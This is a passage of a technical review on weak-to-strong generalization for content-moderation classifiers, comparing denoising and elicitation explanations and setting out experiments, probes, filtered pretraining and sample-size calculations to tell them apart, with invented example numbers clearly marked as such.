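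Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared the students' own labels with gold labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The students' own labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. Denoising would predict the reverse, since random errors should cancel out and a model's own errors should not. The result makes sense if examples in a prompt help the model identify a concept, since random errors would make that harder. The result may not carry over to fine-tuning on thousands of labels, where Burns and colleagues found that random errors did little damage.

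To adapt this to moderation, a tester would need labels that can contradict each other, and "safe" and "unsafe" labels on unrelated texts never do. Without the consistency constraint, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label. Comparing texts in pairs ("A is more harmful than B") would solve this. If the student then scores as well as it did after training on the labeler's verdicts, that training did little more than identify which concept to apply.

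A failure would again be hard to interpret. An older label-free method, which fits a linear probe using only logical consistency, reached 53% on Alpaca, although the same model could reach 68%. The smallest model in the study had 8 billion parameters and fell somewhat short of gold-label performance on TruthfulQA. A student with half a billion parameters may be too weak for the search to work, even if it has a rough concept of harm.

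### Known answers against smoothed labels

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), one training method uses both mechanisms, and the paper measures what happens without each. The labeler has 1.8 billion parameters and the student 14 billion. A classifier first predicts which questions the student can already answer correctly, and on those the student trains on its own answers. On the rest it trains on the labeler's answers after some smoothing across similar texts:

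smoothed label = 0.9 × labeler's label + 0.1 × average label of the other texts, weighted by similarity

These are the PGRs on three of Burns and colleagues' language tasks:

| Method | Science questions | Yes/no reading questions | Commonsense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Without selecting known answers | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
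| Without smoothing | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Removing the student's known answers hurt more than removing smoothing on every task, and on the last one it eliminated the improvement. This favors elicitation, but the comparison limited how much averaging could help, because smoothing could change a label by at most a tenth and ordinary fine-tuning had probably already averaged out many random errors. The classifier also learned from gold labels on a separate dataset, which a team with only a labeler wouldn't have.

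Still, a moderation team could check the elicitation explanation by using a few hundred gold labels to find the kinds of text that the untrained student judges well. If the explanation is right, the trained student will correct the labeler mainly on those kinds of text.

### Probing the frozen activations

A linear probe like Burns and colleagues', fitted to the untrained student with gold labels, can find knowledge that a prompt fails to bring out. But with enough gold labels, the probe could learn from scratch which texts count as harmful, using features unrelated to a concept of harm. A better test leaves the kinds of text that the labeler consistently gets wrong out of the probe's training data. The tester might fit the probe to texts about drugs, weapons and fraud, then test it on harmless questions about killing computer processes and on real threats. If the probe separates them, the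 student's activations already distinguished harm from violent vocabulary. Fitting the same probe to word counts shows how much of this separation a keyword model could achieve.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide some of the best evidence that language models represent harm internally. They studied chat models, which refuse many harmful requests. A probe that seems to detect harm in such a model might only detect that the model is about to refuse, so they looked for a representation of harm separate from refusal.

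They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that tells the model to reply. Instructions grouped by whether the model would refuse them at the later point, but by whether they were harmful at the earlier one. There, harmful instructions that the model went on to accept still grouped with the other harmful ones. They used the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions as a "harmfulness direction".

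To test whether the model used this direction, Zhao and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. The model's answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy would be, because changing the representation changed the model's answer.

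They then built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies an instruction by the group its activations fall into. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, the labeler in Cruz Filho and colleagues' project. So a general-purpose model can have internal information about harm that isn't reflected in a specialized labeler's verdicts. The elicitation explanation depends on this being possible, but Latent Guard learned from examples of harmful and harmless instructions, not from Llama Guard's verdicts.

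The harmfulness directions also differed between categories of harm, so a tester should probe each category separately. A student might represent violence well and leaked personal information poorly. These were chat models, so safety training may have created or sharpened the directions, and the results don't show what a small base model has learned from pretraining alone.

### Probes also succeed without pretraining

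A probe can find more than a model's answers reveal, even when the model had no pretraining. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights on datasets with 20% to 100% of the labels replaced at random. Training stopped when the networks had memorized nearly all the labels or after 500 rounds. The networks' accuracy on new images rose early, then fell as they memorized the wrong labels.

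Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe for individual layers using the same corrupted labels. For each class, the probe found the directions in which that class's activations varied, then assigned a new image to the class whose directions the image's activations matched most closely. Early in training, the probe was usually about as accurate as the network. Later, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less. In many cases, they could improve the network immediately by replacing its last-layer weights with those of a second, linear probe.

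If a trained moderation student's activations separate harmful from harmless content better than its verdicts do, it may have learned that separation from the labeler's labels. The tester should therefore probe the student before training.

High probe accuracy before training doesn't prove that the student had already learned the concept, because Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes scored well above chance on networks that still had their random initial weights. When many labels were wrong, probes on the early layers of one such network were more accurate than the network itself ever was during training. Those layers had 16,384 dimensions, which may have made the classes easier to separate. The tester should run the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of the student and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence of prior knowledge.

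### Pretraining with and without toxic text

Measurements taken before a student is trained on labels can show that it already had a concept of harm, but not that this concept caused it to beat its labeler. To test that, researchers have to change what the student learns in pretraining. Two studies did this with toxic text, though neither trained its models on a labeler's decisions.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each page's toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic tool, the Perspective API, and removed pages above various thresholds. For one version, they instead removed the least toxic pages. They then fine-tuned every model on the same human-labeled datasets of offensive language and hate speech.

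| Pretraining text | Share of C4 kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Everything | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Pages above 0.5 removed | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Pages above 0.3 removed | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter lowered scores by an average of 5.2%. Most of the drop was on DynaHate, which contains texts people wrote to fool classifiers, while scores on ToxiGen hardly changed. Exposure to toxic text seems to matter most for difficult cases, and later training on human labels didn't make up for its absence.

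The strictest filter also removed 39% of the pretraining text, which could have weakened the model overall. Its scores on ordinary question answering fell too, by 2.7% on average. But when Longpre and colleagues used a different filter to remove over half of the text for low quality, the models got better at identifying toxicity. The smaller dataset alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop in toxicity identification.

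Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided that problem by keeping the clean text constant. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. As the share of 4chan posts rose from zero to 25%, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic text in ToxiGen.

They also fitted a linear probe to each of the model's attention heads, the small units that move information between words. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes were more accurate by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average (p = 0.0002). The gain is small, and the test seems to treat the heads of a model as independent samples, which would make the p-value too low. But the number of very accurate heads also grew. In the model trained with 4chan text, about 11 of the 50 vocabulary items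 closest to the toxicity direction were toxic, compared with 6 in the model trained only on C4.

Li and colleagues propose a reason for this. A network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where vᵢ is the unit vector for concept i. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features started out more entangled than the rest, and adding data about them reduced the difference. By this account, a student that read little about harm might store it almost on top of "violent vocabulary", and would then find it hard to tell a threat from a question about a frozen process.

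Another of their results looks like elicitation. They gave each model the same additional training on pairs of better and worse replies, then measured how toxic its writing was on a scale from 0 to 100. The model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before this training (49.5 against 41.4) but less toxic after it (27.5 against 38.9). The same training had a larger effect on the model trained on more toxic text, although they measured this in the models' writing and not in classification.

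However, 4chan posts contain slang, sarcasm and arguments, so they teach a model about more than toxicity. Adding a moderate amount of them also raised the models' scores on a general knowledge test. A useful control would add the same number of posts from an equally informal but friendly forum.

The missing step is to train both kinds of model on the same labeler's verdicts, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The comparison should use PGR instead of raw scores, because the model pretrained on toxic text also scores higher when trained on gold labels.

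### Why a randomly initialized student is a poor control

Starting the student from random weights would take much less compute than pretraining a new model, but it would remove the student's knowledge of language along with its knowledge of harm. Such a student can't represent "stalk" and "follow without her noticing" as similar in meaning, so it can't average labels over paraphrases. Both explanations therefore predict that it will do badly.

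The control is informative only if the student beats the labeler. If a model without pretraining beat the labeler by as much as the pretrained student did, the student's concept of harm would not be needed to explain the gain. A classifier based on word counts can test this with little compute. Such a classifier outscored both pretrained students on Cruz Filho and colleagues' reference prompts, so pretraining gave the students no visible advantage there.

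### LionGuard's embeddings

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), which describes a moderation classifier for Singaporean English, seems to offer a natural experiment. Foo and Khoo labeled 138,000 forum posts with GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, then trained a safe/unsafe classifier on the roughly 100,000 posts on which all three agreed. The classifier was a linear model on top of a frozen embedding model, which turns each post into a list of numbers. Foo and Khoo tried several embedding models with the same labels.

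The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarize precision and recall over all decision thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.08, the share of posts that are unsafe. The last column shows the scores after further pretraining on 500,000 unlabeled local posts.

| Embedding model | Parameters | PR-AUC | After further pretraining |
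|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Large | 326 million | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| SingBERT | 110 million | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| BERT Large | 340 million | 0.183 | – |
| BERT Base | 110 million | 0.178 | – |
| BGE Small | 24 million | 0.171 | – |
| HateBERT | 110 million | 0.083 | 0.187 |

BGE Large outperformed HateBERT, but this doesn't establish that only BGE Large had a concept of harm for the labels to bring out. HateBERT is a version of BERT with extra pretraining on offensive Reddit comments. If prior exposure to abuse were decisive, it should have been one of the best models here, but it did no better than guessing. SingBERT, which had learned from Singaporean English, also did badly.

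Technical causes are more likely. BGE models are trained to represent a whole text as one useful list of numbers, while BERT models usually need fine-tuning before their output works that way. Foo and Khoo kept the models frozen during classifier training, which puts BERT models at a disadvantage whatever they have learned. That doesn't explain why BGE Small failed, since it comes from the same family as the best-performing model. Foo and Khoo suggest that both size and the type of pretraining matter, but a drop from 0.819 to 0.171 within one family is large enough to justify checking for a bug or a badly scaled input.

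HateBERT's scores on separate harm categories also suggest a problem with the scoring. They all fall between 0.063 and 0.079, although 7.3% of posts counted as toxic and only 0.06% as encouraging self-harm. Random guessing would score about 0.0006 on self-harm, so HateBERT did over a hundred times better than chance on the rarest category but only about as well as chance on the most common one.

Even if every number in the table were right, it would provide little evidence about the two explanations, because the same three language models labeled both the training and test data. A score of 0.819 means that the classifier reproduces those models' verdicts well, including their mistakes. Foo and Khoo also had three people label each of 11,997 posts. All three agreed on whether a post was unsafe only 53% of the time, but the posts they agreed on could serve as a gold set. Fine-tuning each model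 fully and scoring both it and the labelers on that set would properly test the explanations.

### How many labels the student needs

Elicitation predicts a gain from only a few labels, while denoising predicts a gain that grows with the number of labels. To see which happens, the tester can train students on different numbers of the labeler's labels (for example, 20, 100, 500, 2,500 and 10,000) and plot accuracy against the number used.

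Suppose the texts fall into 200 kinds, such as stalking requests and questions about computer processes, and the labeler makes random errors 15% of the time. As calculated earlier, a majority of five labels is wrong only 2.7% of the time, so averaging out the errors within each kind would take about 1,000 labels, five per kind. With only 20 labels, at least 180 kinds have none. A student that beat its labeler after training on those 20 must be using something that connects the kinds, and a concept of harm is the obvious candidate.

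Students improve with more labels even when all the labels are correct, so the tester needs a second curve for students trained on gold labels. If both curves level off after 100 labels, the student probably had the concept already. If the gold curve levels off early and the noisy-label curve keeps rising, the additional labels are helping to cancel errors. Small samples vary a lot, so each point should average several random draws. With 20 labels, fine-tuning may fail because the student hasn't learned the answer format, so a prompt or a linear probe is a better way to use them.

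Burns and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test on seven language tasks. They put five examples with a weak model's labels into the student's prompt and did no fine-tuning. Small students did poorly. The largest matched or beat the same models fine-tuned on all the weak labels, although fine-tuning that mixed in the student's own answers was generally better still.

Five labels are too few for much averaging. A labeler that is 70% accurate gets one or two of them wrong, and five examples can't cover the range of questions in a task. For the largest models, this is strong evidence of elicitation. But the prompt also described the task, for instance by asking whether an answer to a science question was correct, so the weak labels may have contributed very little. On many of these tasks, the largest models also did about as well with five correctly labeled examples as after fine-tuning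 on gold labels. Moderation students are closer in size to the small models, for which the method failed.

An early gain isn't conclusive for a moderation student either. If its pretrained features group most harmful texts together, 20 labels are enough to classify the whole group by vote. Whether that group counts as a concept of harm or a useful similarity is partly a matter of definition. The labeler's blind spots are a better test, because a vote among similar texts would repeat the labeler's mistakes there.

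### Replacing harm with an invented rule

A tester can invent a concept that the student can't have learned in pretraining, such as a rule that a text is "forbidden" if it mentions both a kitchen utensil and a body of water. The student can recognize spoons and lakes, but it has no reason to have stored the combination as a concept. Training it on labels that follow this rule, with errors like the labeler's added, shows how much it can improve on its labels without prior knowledge of the target.

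To keep the error pattern, the tester uses the same training texts and mislabels exactly those that the labeler misjudged for harm. Questions about frozen processes that the labeler wrongly flagged as harmful will then mostly have the wrong label under the new rule too. The number of texts that break the rule should be about the same as the number that were harmful, so the tester may need to add mentions of spoons and lakes to some texts. The tester should also check that false alarms and misses are about as common as before.

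Suppose the labeler is 85% accurate on harm, a student trained on its labels reaches 89%, and one trained on gold labels reaches 93%, giving a PGR of 0.5. For the invented rule, the training labels are also 85% accurate, and a student trained on correct labels also reaches 93%. If the student trained on the flawed labels reaches 89%, denoising is enough to explain the original gain on harm. If it stays near 85%, elicitation becomes much more plausible.

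With correct labels, accuracy on the invented rule has to be similar to accuracy on harm. Otherwise, one is harder to learn than the other. A rule that depends on a single keyword would be too easy, because even a classifier that only counts words would learn it despite random label errors.

A smaller gain on the invented rule wouldn't settle whether the student already knew about harm, because denoising could also work less well on that rule. Harmful texts tend to resemble one another, but a recipe that mentions a lake and a fishing story with a ladle in it both fit the invented rule, and each is much more like other texts of its own kind. The student would therefore have fewer similar texts to average over. Testing several invented rules would help, especially ones that follow natural groupings of text. An equal gain would be easier to interpret, since the student can't have learned the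 invented rule before training.

None of the moderation projects described so far ran this test on its student. Wen, Ankner and colleagues came closest. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and defined that one as the better poem. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their label-free method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

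This confirms that elicitation without labels can't find an arbitrary preference, but the full test also requires training a student on flawed labels for the invented rule, which is missing here. A moderation team could add that step, and the gold labels would cost far less than new human judgments of harm because a program or a careful annotator can apply a rule about spoons and lakes with few disputes.

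## Combining the tests for one classifier: a worked design

Each of these tests leaves open a question that another can resolve. Voting shows which of the labeler's errors are systematic, but not why a student corrects some of them. Pretraining a student without harmful text shows what prior knowledge contributes, but only if the labels contain errors that this knowledge could correct. A study that varies both the labels and the pretraining can identify the systematic errors and test whether prior knowledge helps the student correct them.

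This design uses a hypothetical guard model with half a billion parameters, trained on 10,000 verdicts from a language model, its labeler. All numbers for the guard model, the labeler and the test set are invented. As in the earlier voting example, the labeler makes 100 systematic errors and 50 slips on 1,000 gold-labeled texts, so it is 85% accurate, or 90% with voting.

### The crossed design

The developers pretrain an ordinary student on normal web text and a filtered student on a modified copy of that text. In the copy, they replace passages on violence, abuse and crime with harmless text that is equally informal, so that both students train on the same amount of text.

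The filter should remove passages or single words rather than whole pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

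The developers then fine-tune copies of each student on the same 10,000 texts with three kinds of labels: the labeler's verdicts, the voted labeler's verdicts, and gold labels with random flips that match the labeler's errors by category and direction. They also train one copy of each student on unflipped gold labels.

The ordinary gold-trained student makes 60 mistakes on the test set, 40 of them on the texts that the labeler consistently gets wrong. The filtered gold-trained student makes 90, of which 60 are on those texts. If the training set is large enough for random errors to cancel completely, the predicted accuracies are these (all invented):

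| Training labels | Ordinary student, pure denoising | Ordinary student, mixture | Ordinary student, pure elicitation | Filtered student, all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler's verdicts | 88% | 91% | 94% | 87% |
| Voted labeler's verdicts | 88% | 91% | 94% | 87% |
| Gold labels with random flips | 94% | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Gold labels | 94% | 94% | 94% | 91% |

Under pure denoising, both students avoid the slips but copy all 100 systematic errors and add 20 or 30 mistakes of their own. Under pure elicitation, the ordinary student applies its harm concept as well as if it had trained on gold labels, while the filtered student lacks that concept and can only average the labels. If both mechanisms operate, the ordinary student corrects 30 systematic errors, half as many as its copy trained on gold labels.

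The ordinary student's 94% would not by itself prove elicitation, because averaging alone could produce it if neither student could detect the pattern in the systematic errors. The design includes the filtered student to identify this case, since that student would then reach 91% instead of 87%.

The other rows are checks. If students trained on the voted labels do better than those trained on the original ones, training on the original labels did not cancel all the slips. If students trained on labels with random flips do worse than those trained on gold labels, 10,000 labels are too few to average out the flips completely, and the developers should lower their predictions accordingly.

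### Three quantities to compare

| Quantity (invented values) | Pure denoising | Mixture | Pure elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary student's gain over the voted labeler | −2 points | +1 point | +4 points |
| Systematic errors that the ordinary student corrects | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Gain over the labeler, ordinary minus filtered | 1 point | 4 points | 7 points |
| The same difference in PGR | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

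The third row is misleading without the fourth. Under pure denoising, the ordinary student gains 3 of a possible 9 points over the labeler and the filtered student gains 2 of a possible 6, so both achieve 0.33 of their possible gain. The filtered student has less to gain because it is 3 points worse when trained on gold labels. Comparing only the gains of 3 and 2 points would make a third of the ordinary student's gain seem to depend on knowledge of harm.

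This handicap can be large and is hard to predict. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4 lowered scores on their hardest test set by 8.6 points, but the same threshold applied to the Pile, another large text collection, lowered them by only 2.8.

PGR doesn't fully remove the handicap. If the filtered student made 40 mistakes outside the systematic errors instead of 30, its PGR under pure denoising would be 0.2, not 0.33. The developers should therefore also measure the number of systematic errors each student corrects, as a share of those its gold-trained copy corrects. Under pure denoising, that share is zero for both students, however many other mistakes they make.

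### How many gold texts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and D is the share of texts on which exactly one model is right. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a three-point difference and D = 0.07, the formula gives about 600 texts. If the models disagree more, with D = 0.20, it gives about 1,740.

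Smaller differences take far more texts to detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) simulated a two-point difference between models that agree on 90% of items. The simulated tests detected the difference about a quarter of the time with 500 items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. In the mixture above, detecting the ordinary student's one-point lead over the voted labeler would take about 3,900 texts. Estimating the share of systematic errors corrected takes fewer. If 1,000 gold texts include 100 systematic errors and the student corrects 30 of them, the 95% interval for that share is roughly 22% to 40%, well above zero.

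A gold set with many rewordings of the same texts gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An error that much larger would require nine times as many texts to reach the precision implied by the naive figure.

A difference between two gains is harder to detect than a gain itself. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a study with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect a difference between groups that is half as large as that effect. In a calculation on the statistics blog Data Colada, detecting a 70% reduction in an effect takes four times as many subjects per group as the original study had. Both calculations assume different subjects in each group. Here every student judges the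 same texts, which makes differences easier to detect, but the comparison still involves four students.

Data Colada also warns against concluding that the two students' gains differ just because the ordinary student's gain is significant and the filtered student's isn't. The developers have to test the difference between the gains directly.

### How many training runs

The formula treats each student as fixed, but retraining it with another random seed changes its score. If s is the standard deviation between runs and m is the number of runs per student, a three-point difference is detectable when

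(D − δ²)/n + 2s²/m ≤ (δ/2.8)²

With D = 0.07, this requires the following numbers of runs. When only a few are required, adding one or two more is safer.

| Gold texts | Runs per student, s = 1 point | Runs per student, s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 9 |

More runs can't make up for a small test set, because every run is scored on the same texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes this point about studies that report only the variation between seeds. The reverse mistake, reporting only the sampling error, is also common. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as that error.

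The value of s depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance over five seeds of 18.2 on one language task and 0.07 on another (standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 points), and suggests larger datasets as one reason for the lower variance. A three-run pilot gives a poor estimate of s, since an observed standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.5 to 6. The pilot should not set the target difference either. Three points is a sensible target if a gain of that size would change what the developers do next.

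For the comparison between the ordinary and filtered students, s also has to include random variation from pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models from eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when only the initial weights varied.

Each ordinary student should be paired with a filtered one that has the same initial weights and sees the shared text in the same order, because pairing can make the difference between them less sensitive to the random seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by 0.5 points over three seeds, but the gain from the paper's method varied by only 0.2. On a grammar test in the same paper, however, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

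Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed a bootstrap for this situation in *The MultiBERTs*. It resamples both pretraining runs and test texts with replacement and recalculates the result each time, so one interval covers random variation from both. The developers could resample whole pairs of twins and recalculate the difference in PGR, provided neither gold-trained student scores close to the labeler.

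This would take a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues used about 1,728 chip-hours for each pretraining run of BERT-Base, so five pairs of that size would take over 17,000, and the hypothetical guard model is several times larger. Developers can estimate the variation between runs before committing to this. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released enough pretraining runs to give ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of pretraining, on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of just 0.1 points, but this probably understates the full variation because the runs shared their first 90%.

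### A version without pretraining

Most moderation teams can't run the tests that require pretraining a model, but they can run the others, starting with those that provide the most information for their cost. The costs in this example are invented.

| Order | Test | Added cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voted labeler, with the existing student rescored on the systematic errors | 15,000 labeler calls | Whether the student corrects anything that voting doesn't |
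| 2 | Prompting and probing the student before fine-tuning | A few hours of computing | Whether it already judged those texts correctly |
| 3 | Gold-trained and matched-noise students | 10,000 human labels, 10 training runs | How much the pattern in the labeler's errors matters |
| 4 | Invented rule with the labeler's error pattern | 10 training runs | Whether the same gain occurs without prior knowledge |
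| 5 | Students trained on different numbers of labels | 50 training runs | Whether a few labels are enough |

The team should first confirm that the student beats its labeler. Rathi and Radford found that classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels beat their labeler when the labels applied to individual tokens, but consistently did worse than it when the labels applied to whole documents, as they usually do in moderation.

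If the student corrects almost none of the 100 systematic errors in the first test, there is nothing left for elicitation to explain, and no further tests are needed. If it corrects 30 or more, the second test shows whether it classified those same texts correctly before fine-tuning.

The third test costs the most because it needs human labels, but the fourth and fifth can reuse them. A team that trained on public datasets with existing human labels could run it earlier. The invented rule then replaces the filtered student, since it also removes prior knowledge, but by changing the target instead of the pretraining. It is a weaker substitute because harm and the invented rule may differ in how often similar texts share a label.

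### If both students gain equally

Suppose the ordinary student reaches 94% and the filtered student 91%, so both have a PGR of 1. The most obvious explanation is that the gain didn't need a prior concept of harm, and that the systematic errors acted like random noise for both students. The same result could also occur if the study was too small to show a difference, or if the filter didn't remove the concept.

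To rule out the first problem, the developers need an equivalence test, because a nonsignificant difference is not enough. Before seeing the results, they choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say 0.15 in PGR. They then check that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±0.15.

The filter is harder to check. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in their filter's error rate made the filter significantly less effective. A model can also learn about harm from harmless text such as news and legal writing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering durably kept knowledge of biological threats out of models but did not durably prevent toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests.

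The filtered student might also recognize harmful texts simply because they are unfamiliar. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, linear probes on models that had read almost no medical text still separated medical words from others nearly as well as usual. The same models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating what they had seen in training from what they hadn't. They expect this to work less well for toxicity, because a filtered model will have seen the same words in harmless contexts.

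So the follow-up, before fine-tuning, is to probe the filtered student on texts that are all unfamiliar, such as a request for help with stalking and a victim's account of being stalked. If it can already separate them, the filter failed and the equal gains prove little. If it can't, yet corrects the systematic errors after fine-tuning, denoising is the better explanation.

### If the filtered student fails on gold labels

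If the filtered student reaches only 84% with gold labels, below the labeler's 85%, its PGR is meaningless. A failure when trained on the labeler's verdicts would not be evidence about elicitation either, because the student can't learn the task even from correct labels.

The developers should first test the model on a task unrelated to harm, such as sorting news stories by topic. If it does badly there too, the filter damaged its general language ability, and they should filter more precisely or replace more of the lost text.

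If the student fails only on harm, more gold labels may help. Otherwise the developers need a milder filter. When Longpre and colleagues removed only 14% of C4's text, toxicity identification fell by 1.6% on average, less than a third of the drop with their strictest filter. Because a milder filter leaves more knowledge of harm, the developers could pretrain several students with increasing amounts of harmful text, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan posts. If elicitation is the explanation, PGR should rise with the amount of harmful text, as long as the gold-trained students remain well above the labeler.

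They can also use the students they already have by restricting the comparison to texts that both gold-trained students judge correctly. These will mostly be easier texts, so the result may not hold for borderline cases.

### If the gain vanishes on a second gold set

Suppose the student beats its labeler by four points on one set of 500 texts but shows no gain on another. The first result may overstate the gain. In the simulation by Card and colleagues, the 500-item tests that found a significant difference overstated it by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a true gain of two points appeared as about four. A second test of that size would miss the same real difference three times out of four. The developers should check whether the interval on the second set includes a gain of two points. If it does, they need more texts before they look for another cause of the discrepancy.

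If the second set is large enough to rule out a worthwhile gain, either the texts or the annotators' conventions differ between the two sets. To find out which, the second set's annotators can relabel a few hundred texts from the first set under their own policy, without seeing any model's labels. If the student's lead disappears on the relabeled texts, the student had only learned the first set's conventions. If the lead remains, the difference comes from the texts. The second set may contain few texts of the kinds on which the student corrects its labeler, which the developers can check by comparing scores for each kind of text.

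### What a published claim should report

Anyone who claims that denoising or elicitation explains a classifier's lead should report:

- the labeler's exact version, prompt and settings, and the source of every training label that didn't come from it
- the number of gold texts on which both models, only the student, only the labeler or neither was right, with rewordings counted as one group
- the voted labeler's accuracy, the number of votes, and the student's score on the errors that survived voting
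- the scores of the gold-trained and matched-noise students, and an interval for PGR
- the score of every training run, with pretraining and fine-tuning seeds listed separately
- the result on a second gold set from different annotators
- a null test, in which the whole analysis compares two students that differ only in their random seed and should find no effect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, along with equivalence tests, to detect changes in models' behavior.

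A claim of denoising also needs evidence that the student copies the errors it can predict, or that it gains as much on an invented rule. If the claim rests on two gains being equal, the authors should state the margin they chose in advance. A claim of elicitation needs the student's accuracy on the systematic errors, measured with a probe before fine-tuning, and the same probe's accuracy on a randomly initialized copy of the student. If the claim rests on a filtered student, the authors should also report how much harmful text the filter missed and the student's performance on tasks unrelated to harm.
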